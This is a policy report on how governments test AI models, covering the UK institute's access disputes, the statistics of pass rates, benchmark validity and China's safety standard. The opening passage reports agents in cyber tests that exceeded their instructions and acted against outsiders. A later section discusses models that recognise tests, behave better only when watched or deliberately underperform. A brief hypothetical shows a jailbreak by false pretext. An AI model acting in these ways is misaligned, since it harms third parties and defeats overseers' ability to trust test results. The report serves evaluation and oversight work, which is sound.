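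The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it then tightened its control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By the start of October, it was able to resume most of its testing.

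The incident also shows that agents can exceed their instructions and act against outsiders, at least in tests that give them wide freedom to hack. It is weak evidence of how often they do this in ordinary use, because the actions occurred in a few runs in an unusual setting.

The reforms may make some test results harder to interpret. An agent with restricted internet access lacks something that a real attacker has, so its failure is less reassuring. Testers could build a simulated internet instead, but they would need to check that it resembled the real one closely enough. The institute has good reason to accept this drawback, because a public body that tests for harm can hardly justify causing harm through its tests.

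### Testing by consent

An institute needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before its release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute has no legal power to demand it. According to Computer Weekly, a parliamentary committee was already worried in 2024 about reports that some developers had not given the institute their models in time, despite a voluntary agreement the year before.

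Testing in the United States is also voluntary. An executive order of June 2, 2026, called for a framework for testing whether the most advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, the White House completed the framework by its August deadline, and developers can choose whether to take part.

In September, the American government hindered British testing of new models. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them, according to press reports summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior American official said the reason was that "they're American companies" and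 that the policy applied to every new frontier model.

The institute could still test released products, as any customer could. But it could no longer test models before release, when a developer can most easily fix a problem, and it lost any deeper access the companies might have given it. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the White House changed its position in October. The institute regained access after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count.

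Access to models does not ensure that the public learns the test results. Raconteur found that the British institute had published only two detailed evaluations, although it had tested many more models. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the American centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News, its staff now answer informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about their independence. Outsiders can question CAISI's conclusion about DeepSeek V4 Pro only because it published its methods and scores.

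### Powers or goodwill?

On November 18, 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked the British government to fill ten gaps in its arrangements for AI safety. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee calls for definitions of acceptable harms and levels of risk, legal powers of access to models, and independent verification of developers' safety claims. It is also concerned that incident reporting is not compulsory and that there is no power to halt a deployment.

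Defining acceptable risk may be the hardest of these tasks. A tester who finds that a model can help novices with part of an attack has no agreed point at which to call for a delay. In 2024, the institute began work on capability thresholds, abilities that should trigger action if a test detects them. The committee argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. It also notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

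There is a good case for keeping the tests voluntary. A company may show more to a technical partner than to an inspector who can punish it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release under the present voluntary system. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it does not seek to mandate requirements. It wants to work with companies on good practice that could later inform formal standards. The science is also changing quickly, so a law that prescribed particular tests might soon require the wrong ones. In 2024, the institute considered the field too young to certify a model as safe.

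*Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*, from the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, argues that making the AI Security Institute a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. It also favours a narrow law on frontier AI that leaves the technical details to others, so that those details can change. These positions are compatible because a separate regulator could demand access while the institute did the testing. The arguments for voluntary testing therefore count more against making the institute a regulator than against a legal right of access.

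Such a right would have limits. The committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then release it there late or not at all. In September, a legal power might have left Anthropic and OpenAI with contradictory demands from two governments.

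The British government has not ruled out legislation. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told the committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On November 30, Burnham named independent verification, possibly by experts working inside the companies, as one of four principles for international talks. He quoted a letter in which the institute warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also saw no reliable proof that current safety methods would work for more powerful systems. Burnham hopes for an agreement in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency.

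## How far can a test score be trusted?

A legal right to test models would give a government more results, but not more accurate ones. A score can mislead because the tester asked too few questions, asked about the wrong thing or marked the answers badly. The model may also have seen the questions in training, or behave differently because it recognises the test. Only the chance error that comes from asking too few questions has an exact formula.

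### How chance affects a pass rate

Suppose a chatbot would correctly answer a share p of all the questions its users might ask, and a tester draws n of them at random. The tester scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the average score is p. A right answer lies 1 − p above that average and a wrong one lies p below it. The variance, or average squared distance, is therefore

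p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If the answers are independent, their variances add up to np(1 − p). Dividing the number of right answers by n gives the pass rate, and divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

About 95% of samples give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. For 200 questions and a rate of 90%, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so the margin of error is 4.2 points.

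The simple formula is less accurate for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The guide puts the 95% range at 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson interval, a more accurate formula. The simple formula gives 76% to 90%. A model that gets 87 right may be no better, because the margin of error on the difference between the two scores is about ten points if the models answered different questions.

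When a model makes no mistakes, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester had proved that the model never fails. A better approach is to ask how high the failure rate f could be without making a clean result surprising. The chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean answers, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million uses would produce 10,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 answers are too few to show this. A single failure among the 300 raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean answers.

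### Wrong decisions near the pass mark

Suppose a regulator asks 200 questions and requires 180 right answers, or 90%. A chatbot's chance of passing depends on the share it would get right in the long run:

| True share of right answers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 86% | 6% |
| 88% | 23% |
| 90% | 56% |
| 92% | 88% |
| 94% | 99% |

Nearly a quarter of chatbots with a true rate of 88% would pass, and about one in eight with a true rate of 92% would fail. If developers can retake the test with fresh questions, a chatbot with a true rate of 88% has a 54% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A government that ties market access to a threshold, as China does, therefore needs a rule about retakes.

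The regulator could raise the pass mark to 188. A chatbot with a true rate of 90% would then pass only about 3% of the time, but one with a true rate of 92% would fail about 82% of the time. Asking more questions reduces both kinds of error. With 2,000 questions and a pass mark of 1,800, a chatbot with a true rate of 88% would pass about 0.3% of the time, and one with a true rate of 92% would almost never fail.

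### Related questions and repeated runs

These calculations treat every answer as a separate piece of evidence. But test questions often come in groups, like the nine questions that CitizenQuery-UK has for each page of the British government's website. A chatbot that has misunderstood the page may get most of its group wrong. If the answers within groups of m questions have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of questions is

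n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 200 questions come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they give about as much information as 67 independent questions. The margin of error at a 90% pass rate grows from 4.2 percentage points to 7.2. Correlation also weakens the rule of three. If the 300 clean answers came from 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the wording never affected the result, the tester has only 30 independent clean answers, and the failure rate could be as high as 10%.

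Running the same questions again also adds less evidence than the number of answers suggests. With n questions and k runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(B + W/k) / n

where B is the variance between questions and W the variance between runs of the same question. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions ten times each. If the chatbot always gets the same 80 right and the same 20 wrong, W is zero and the extra runs add nothing. The standard error is 4 points, although 1,000 independent answers would have given 1.3. But if the chatbot has an 80% chance on every question in every run, B is zero and a repeated question is worth as much as a new one.

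In February 2026, NIST published a guide to such statistics, NIST AI 800-3. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (its performance on all similar questions). Repeated runs can measure benchmark accuracy almost exactly, but generalized accuracy stays uncertain if the benchmark has few questions. A regulator usually needs generalized accuracy, because the public will ask different questions from those in the benchmark. NIST tested 22 leading models and notes that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

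The guide demonstrates a method called generalized linear mixed models. Like the formula CAISI used to compare DeepSeek with American models, it estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. It gives narrower margins of error than simple averages but relies on more assumptions, which testers can only partly check. It also separates variation between questions from variation between runs. A group of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and judgements of whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with the logic results, the table results were more consistent on any one problem but varied more between problems. Failures on the table problems are therefore easier to trace to particular questions and fix.

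Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports similar problems with AI agents in more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 leading models. The same agent often succeeded at a task in one run and failed in the next, and rewording an instruction could make it fail. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. The researchers used only a few benchmarks and call their findings preliminary. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume that a higher-scoring model is also more consistent.

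### Attackers don't choose at random

A random sample of ordinary questions shows how often ordinary users will meet a failure, but reveals little about how easily someone could find one on purpose. If 100 of a million possible wordings of a dangerous request get past an application's safeguards, a random sample of 300 wordings has only a 3% chance of including any of them. An attacker who studies each refusal, changes the wording and tries again may find one that works within an afternoon, and anyone can then use it if the attacker posts it online.

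The rule of three doesn't apply here because it assumes future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. The British institute broke all 22 models it attacked, although about 97% of its attempts failed.

ISED asks evaluators to state whether a result concerns a single attempt or a user who asks the same thing in hundreds of ways. Testers who imitate such a user and never succeed can report how hard they tried, but they can't calculate a failure rate from that.

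### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

A large random sample of questions can give a precise score, but that score is misleading if the questions don't measure the intended ability. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. They began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed them down with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts read the remaining papers.

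| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Uses only artificial tasks | 28.5% |
| Chooses at least some questions at random | 17.1% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |

Even among the benchmarks that defined what they measure, 47.8% defined something contested, such as "harmlessness". Questions chosen for convenience also limit what a score can show. AIME, a mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a high AIME score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

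The percentages are approximate, because experts agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, in a sample of 46 papers). The review covers academic benchmarks rather than tests that governments wrote themselves. But public testers often borrow academic benchmarks, and borrowing one doesn't supply the missing evidence of validity.

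Testers can look for such evidence in the scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two classic checks. Tests of the same ability should give related results (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should be distinguishable (discriminant validity). Suppose a ministry's test of local law ranks 50 models in almost the same order as a test of general science. The law test may be measuring general ability, and a model could score well without having learned much local law. The ministry could check further by asking lawyers to mark a sample of real conversations and comparing their marks with the test scores.

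### Leaked questions

A model that has seen the test questions in training may remember the answers. Suppose a chatbot would get 80% of unseen questions right, but it has memorised the answers to 50 of the 200 questions on a test. Its expected score is 0.75 × 80% + 25% = 85%. The extra five percentage points are larger than the standard error, and asking more questions from the same leaked collection would not remove them.

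Bean and colleagues think leaks are likely even when developers act in good faith, since public questions spread across the web. Models do significantly worse on new problems written to resemble those in GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, which suggests that its questions leaked. Developers also keep the training techniques that raise scores on popular benchmarks, so a benchmark gradually becomes less useful even if no model has seen its questions.

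Testers can include a canary string, an unusual code that helps them or developers find copies of the test in training data. They can also keep some questions private and compare scores on the public and private questions. If a model gets 92% on public questions and 80% on equally difficult private ones, the public score is probably inflated. ISED argues that testers must withhold a large proportion of the questions to reduce this risk substantially, because developers can use published questions to generate similar training material.

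Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the answer key, though. Private questions also may not stay private, because testing a commercial model means sending them through the provider's computers. The tester needs an agreement about what the provider may keep, and should replace some of the questions regularly.

### How often model judges agree with people

A tester with thousands of open answers will probably use a model judge to mark them. The simplest way to check the judge is to count how often it agrees with human markers, but the count can flatter it. If two markers each accept 90% of answers at random, they still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

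κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI models, compared a judge with six people on 90 cases. The judge and the people agreed 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, about as well as the people agreed with each other. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, compared the judge GPT-4o with 18 bilingual markers on 3,000 outputs. Kappa averaged 0.64, and many disagreements were about borderline answers. These results suggest that a judge can do much of the marking in such tests, at least when people have checked its marking on the same kind of answer.

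LLM judges are less reliable on matters such as financial advice than on violence, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026). The team, from Canada's National Research Council and Singapore's IMDA, compared six judges on answers to about 350 prompts in six languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, while the other judges were more lenient. The study had no human marks, so it can't establish which judge is right.

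It also shows that raw agreement can be misleading. The judge Command-A gave the same safety verdict across languages 98.7% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09 because it gave nearly all the advice the same verdict. GPT-4o mini, which had also written the advice, was perfectly consistent because it gave every piece the same safety verdict.

Small marking errors can overwhelm a low failure rate. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are dangerous. The judge catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The measured failure rate is

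0.80 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.5%

The judge is right about 95% of the answers, yet it reports a failure rate of 6.5% when the true rate is 2%. A tester who knows both of the judge's error rates can correct the result: (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2%. To estimate those error rates, people have to mark a sample that includes enough dangerous answers, which are assumed to be rare. If the judge instead reports no failures in 300 answers but misses one dangerous answer in five, the upper limit on the failure rate from the rule of three rises from 1% to 1.25%.

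### Models that recognise a test

Testers often want to know how a language model behaves when it has no reason to think it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and asked whether they came from tests or real use. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined represent test prompts and real prompts differently internally.

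A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and even if it does, it may behave the same. The evidence on whether recognising a test changes behaviour is mixed. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognising a test. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that mentioning being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. The same paper also describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

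A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or worse because it treats a simulation as having no consequences. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. When a safety result is favourable, the main concern is that the model behaves well only in tests.

Suppose a model gave 300 answers without a failure, but recognised 80% of the prompts as tests and behaved differently whenever it did. Only the other 60 answers are evidence about ordinary use, so its failure rate in ordinary use could be as high as 5%, instead of the 1% if all 300 counted. If it recognised every prompt, the test would put no limit on that rate. In practice, the tester doesn't know how many prompts the model recognised or whether that changed its answers. A result with no failures is still some evidence, but the tester can't state its strength as a percentage.

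The problem is much smaller for tests of knowledge. If a chatbot hasn't learned the deadline for a benefits appeal, it can't give the right date just because it recognises a test. The problem is greatest for tests of how a model behaves, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or follows instructions when nobody seems to be watching.

Testers try to make their prompts resemble real use, and some build tests from real conversations, which raises privacy questions. They also read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Testers with white-box access can also look for signs of recognition inside the model. Li and colleagues want evaluators to report how recognisable each benchmark is alongside its results. A department can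 also examine a sample of conversations after launch, when the prompts come from real users, although by then a failure may already have hurt someone.

### When a result expires

A score applies to a particular version of a product. Suppose a department's benefits chatbot passes its test in March. In April the provider updates the model. In May the department adds an instruction to keep answers short, and in June it loosens a filter that was blocking harmless questions. These changes could spoil answers that were right in March or let through answers the filter used to stop, so the March score may no longer be accurate.

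Providers may store a model's weights with less precision to save computing power, limit how much text the model can consider, or introduce a bug in the software that runs it. The International Network warns that testers may not detect the effects of these changes from average scores alone.

A result can also go out of date while the product stays the same. The right answers may change, for example when benefit rules are revised, and a safeguard that worked when the test was run may fail once somebody publishes a new way around it.

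Retesting is more informative if the tester has kept the chatbot's answer to every question. Suppose the chatbot got 180 of 200 questions right in March and 172 in June. If the two tests had used separate samples of questions, the difference of four percentage points would be within the margin of error of about six. But the tester used the same questions and can see that ten right answers became wrong and only two wrong answers became right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so the chatbot has probably become worse on these questions.

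The department could run a short test like this after every change to the instructions or filters, and the full test after a change of model. It would also need a contract that requires the provider to announce updates or keep the tested version available, because otherwise it may not know when to retest.

### What the July 2026 guide can fix

The International Network's guide to automated tests of models builds on the draft guidance on benchmarks that NIST published in January. Its practices address some of these faults better than others.

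| Fault | Practices in the International Network's guide | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Too few questions | Calculate how many are needed; run several trials; report uncertainty | Very rare failures |
| Wrong property measured | Define the property first; inspect the questions; justify the link to real use | Disagreement over contested definitions |
| Leaked questions | Keep questions or answers private; restrict internet access; look for cheating in the records | Leaks before the test that nobody has detected |
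| Unreliable judges | Compare with human marks; try several judges or marking guides | Cases on which people disagree |
| Recognition of the test | Read the records; report any mention of being tested | Recognition that the model doesn't mention |
| Changes to the product | Record the version, provider, prompts and settings; compare with published scores | Changes after the test |
| Deliberate attackers | None, since red teaming is outside the guide's scope | The whole problem |

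The guide, like the British institute, recommends that testers adjust their prompts on different questions from the ones they score. This leaves fewer questions for the score, which increases its margin of error. As a rule of thumb, the guide suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and the rest for the final score. A 200-question benchmark would then leave about 50 for the score, and the margin of error at a 90% pass rate would be about eight percentage points instead of four. Larger benchmarks reduce the problem, because testers don't need more questions for adjustments as the benchmark grows.

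The guide also gives public testers no agreed methods for testing complete applications. The network's members acknowledge in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that best practice for such tests is unsettled. This limits how much of the guide TRACK-LLM could adopt unchanged. NIST's January draft covers the analysis and reporting of results, which the network left out, but it is also voluntary.

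Few testers can afford every practice, and the guide doesn't settle which ones should come first. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's evaluation institute, INESIA, that testers should identify the decision a test will inform and the results that would change it, then begin with light tests. This can save a lot of money. A tester needs about 3,200 questions per chatbot to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 92% of the time, if the two answer separate samples of questions. A ministry that would launch either chatbot doesn't need to know which is better, and could instead spend the money checking the answers most likely to hurt someone.

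## How does China use tests to clear AI services for launch?

China has a long list of official pass marks, whereas Taiwan's draft guideline sets none and Singapore lets each company choose its own. To offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China, a company must test it, file the results with the internet regulator and let officials try it. A national standard specifies how much training data the company should inspect, how many questions it should ask the chatbot and what scores it needs.

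### Which rules are law

The binding rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued them with six other central government bodies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not companies that use a model only for research or internal work.

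Under the Interim Measures, providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content such as incitement to subvert the state. They must also take effective steps against discrimination, respect intellectual property and privacy, and use training data from lawful sources. A service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. The Measures set no pass marks. Officials can warn a provider that breaks the rules, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Other laws add penalties.

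*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets the pass marks. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" in its number means it is a recommended standard, so missing a pass mark does not in itself break the law.

The standard's main text limits illegal or "unhealthy" content in a data source to 5% and requires at least 90% of a model's answers to be acceptable. The other pass marks are in an appendix "for reference", but they were in the main text of the standard's predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards.

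Companies probably can't treat the appendix as optional, though. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the 2024 draft, cites the Chinese technology company NetEase as saying that provincial offices of the CAC often require higher scores than the standard does. NetEase recommends that models refuse at least 97% of forbidden questions, while the standard sets the minimum at 95%. NetEase sells help with compliance, so it has some interest in making the process sound hard.

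### Who runs the tests

The developer runs the standard's tests or hires an outside agency to do so. Under the 2024 document, people in at least three positions had to sign an in-house assessment: the company's legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal side. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that essentially nobody hired an outside agency. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the 2025 standard, so some developers helped to write the test they take. They know what is practical, but they also have a reason to set pass marks they can meet.

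The government then does its own testing. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes the procedure, drawing on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. A company typically first files its algorithm, which is largely a formality. For a public chatbot, it then submits a safety report and its user agreement, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions. It also creates test accounts so that the provincial office of the CAC can try the chatbot before launch. If officials are not satisfied, the company trains the model further and the officials test it again.

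The CAC has not published the questions or pass marks for this second round. Insiders agreed that it concentrates on forbidden content, but the lawyers' accounts conflicted on other points, such as whether provincial offices run the tests themselves or only forward documents to Beijing. A developer can therefore meet every numerical requirement in the standard and still not know whether its chatbot will be approved.

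An application that calls a filed model without changing it only has to register with the local office. According to Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a company that helps foreign firms with the process, changing the model's weights usually means a full filing. An application that relies on an unfiled foreign model generally can't use the registration route either.

### Inspecting the training data

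The Chinese standard has evaluators examine samples of the training data and the supporting records, whereas a European summary of training data contains only what the developer chooses to include.

Before collecting data from a website, a supplier or an open dataset, the developer must check a random sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. Illegal or unhealthy content covers 29 types of risk, including separatism, pornography, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The developer repeats the check after collection and then filters all the data. Evaluators review at least 10% of the records of these checks.

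They also test the filtered data. People read at least 4,000 items of each kind (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% must be acceptable.

Data can meet these marks even if the filter misses most of the unacceptable documents. Suppose every source is at the 5% limit, so that 50 of every 1,000 documents are unacceptable, and the filter removes only 15 of them. Of the 985 documents left, 35 are unacceptable, so human readers would accept 96.4% and the data would pass. The software check could accept 100%, because the standard lets the developer use the same keywords and classification programs for filtering and for checking. If the developer does so, the check will miss the same 35 documents.

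The inspection of licences, contracts and consent works differently. Every item in the sample has to comply:

| Training data | Minimum sample | What evaluators look for |
|---|---|---|
| Open datasets | 10% of the datasets | Compliance with the licence, or a separate authorisation |
| Data the developer collected | 1,000 items | A record of the collection, such as its time and source |
| Part of that sample | 100 items | No content whose owner had forbidden collection |
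| Purchased data | 10% of the transactions | A contract, the supplier's assurances with evidence, and proof that the developer reviewed them |
| Users' input | 10% of it, or 1,000 items | The user's authorisation |
| Data known to contain personal information | 10% of it, or 1,000 items | Consent or another legal basis |
| All training data | 4,000 items | Consent or another legal basis for any personal information found |

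The sample sizes make some of these checks lenient and others very strict. If a developer collected a billion pages and 1% of them (ten million) came from sites that forbid crawling, a sample of 100 would have a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing none of those pages. But if one item in 1,000 contained personal information without consent or another legal basis, a sample of 4,000 would have only a 2% chance of containing no such items. Personal information is common on the web, so a developer's result may depend mostly on how broadly the evaluator interprets "another legal basis".

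Inspecting records can reveal a missing contract, which no test of the model's answers could do, but not a source that the developer left out of the records, because the evaluator draws the sample from them. Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and protecting intellectual property are hard to enforce. L-Squared, an anonymous technology worker in Beijing, argues that companies can use forbidden data and conceal it. The standard's checks don't include comparing the records with the company's storage, but officials could do this because the Interim Measures require providers to explain their training data to inspectors and give them technical help.

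Developers also have a motive to conceal data, because good training text is scarce. In April 2024, Alibaba argued for a more open attitude to training data, with exceptions for national security, personal information and trade secrets. It also argued for relying more on controls over the output. CSET, the American research centre that translated the standard, doubts in its preface that China can enforce the stricter requirements while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

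### How a model can fail a subject and pass

The output test covers the same 29 types of risk and two more, which are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in services such as medical or financial information. The developer writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each political type and each type of discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the others. It then draws at least 1,000 questions at random for a round in which people mark the answers, and at least 1,000 for a round marked by software. An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks, and at least 90% of answers must be acceptable in each round.

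With a bank of exactly 2,000 questions and the minimum number for each type, the draw would look roughly like this:

| Group of risks | Types | Questions in the bank | Expected among 1,000 drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values", such as subversion, violence or false information | 8 | 400 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 225 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 100 | 50 |
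| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy or health | 7 | 140 | 70 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in specific services | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| Extra questions on types the developer chooses | – | 870 | 435 |

Privacy has 20 questions in this bank, so about 10 of the 1,000 drawn will concern it. A model that gives unacceptable answers to all 10 but makes no other mistakes scores 99%. If the draw included all 20, it would score 98%. A model could fail every question on commercial violations and on inaccurate or unhelpful answers, about 70 in all, and still pass with about 93%.

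The same can happen with subjects the government cares about more. If a political type such as separatism has 50 questions, about 25 will be in the draw, and a model could fail all of them and still score 97.5%. A larger bank can make the problem worse. NetEase recommends at least 5,000 to 10,000 questions, and if only 20 out of 10,000 concern privacy, the draw will contain about two.

A separate pass mark for each type would prevent this but would require many more questions. A model that answers 10 privacy questions acceptably could still fail about a quarter of all such questions, at 95% confidence. With 300 questions for each of the 31 types, people would have to judge 9,300 answers instead of 1,000.

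The single score also combines very different mistakes, since the list of risks includes harming the nation's image, age discrimination, revealing trade secrets and giving a patient false information.

The developer can also influence the score, because it writes the questions and can make the 870 extra ones easy. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it doesn't require developers to keep the questions they train on out of the scored test. A high score may therefore reflect only memorised answers.

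The software that marks the answers is another source of error. In September 2026, a testing centre in Shanghai opened a public platform for such tests, mainly to help smaller companies. 上海经信委's *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台* (2026) states that the platform judges forbidden output with at least 95% accuracy. If the platform misjudged 5% of both good and bad answers, a model with 94% acceptable answers would score 89.6% and fail. If instead the 5% of answers it misjudged were all bad ones, a model with only 88% acceptable answers would score 93% and pass.

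### Refusing enough, but not too much

Another test measures refusals. The developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, all about political content or discrimination, and at least 500 that it should answer. The developer then draws a sample of at least 300 questions from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and at most 5% of the second, so it may make up to 15 mistakes on each sample of 300.

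The permitted questions stop a model from passing by refusing everything. They must cover subjects that a cautious developer might prefer to block, including China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". But the developer can choose easy questions on these subjects, such as the dates of a dynasty. A response that gives only the official account of an event also counts as an answer, so the test limits refusals but doesn't measure how much a model leaves out.

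Bit Wise points out that the draft standard required no red teaming, and the final version doesn't either. In a hypothetical example from Bit Wise, a model refuses a direct question about the Tiananmen Square protests but answers when the user claims to be studying foreign misinformation about them. Bit Wise notes that real Chinese chatbots are harder to fool, partly because they usually close a conversation after a refusal. The output test covers what the model produces before any further processing, so the finished application, with its filters, may release fewer forbidden answers than the test score implies.

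### Requirements without numbers

The standard sets some percentages but leaves much to the evaluator's judgement. A developer that uses foreign training data, which in this standard includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must combine it with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion. The standard doesn't specify whether 80% foreign text would be reasonable. A service for medicine, finance or psychological counselling needs protection "appropriate to the level of risk", and the number of staff who monitor a service must suit its size.

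General accuracy has no pass mark. The developer has to take technical measures to improve it, and the evaluator checks the technical documents for those measures, so a chatbot that regularly gives wrong train times could still pass. For intellectual property, the evaluator reads the company's policies, interviews the person responsible and enters some test questions to see whether the service handles the risk "effectively".

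The developer must also repeat the safety assessment after an "important" update to the model, but the standard doesn't define "important." Vague terms like this help one rule fit both a drawing program and a medical chatbot, but two provincial offices could read them differently, and a company can't tell in advance whether it complies.

### Filings since 2024

By August 2024, 190 models had completed the filing, according to Bit Wise. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 446 new filings in 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) gives the total for February 2026. By June 30, 2026, the total was 988 services, according to the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Another 124 were added in July and August, according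 to the same outlet's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The latest figures, for September and October, are in the CAC's (国家网信办) *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 28, 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

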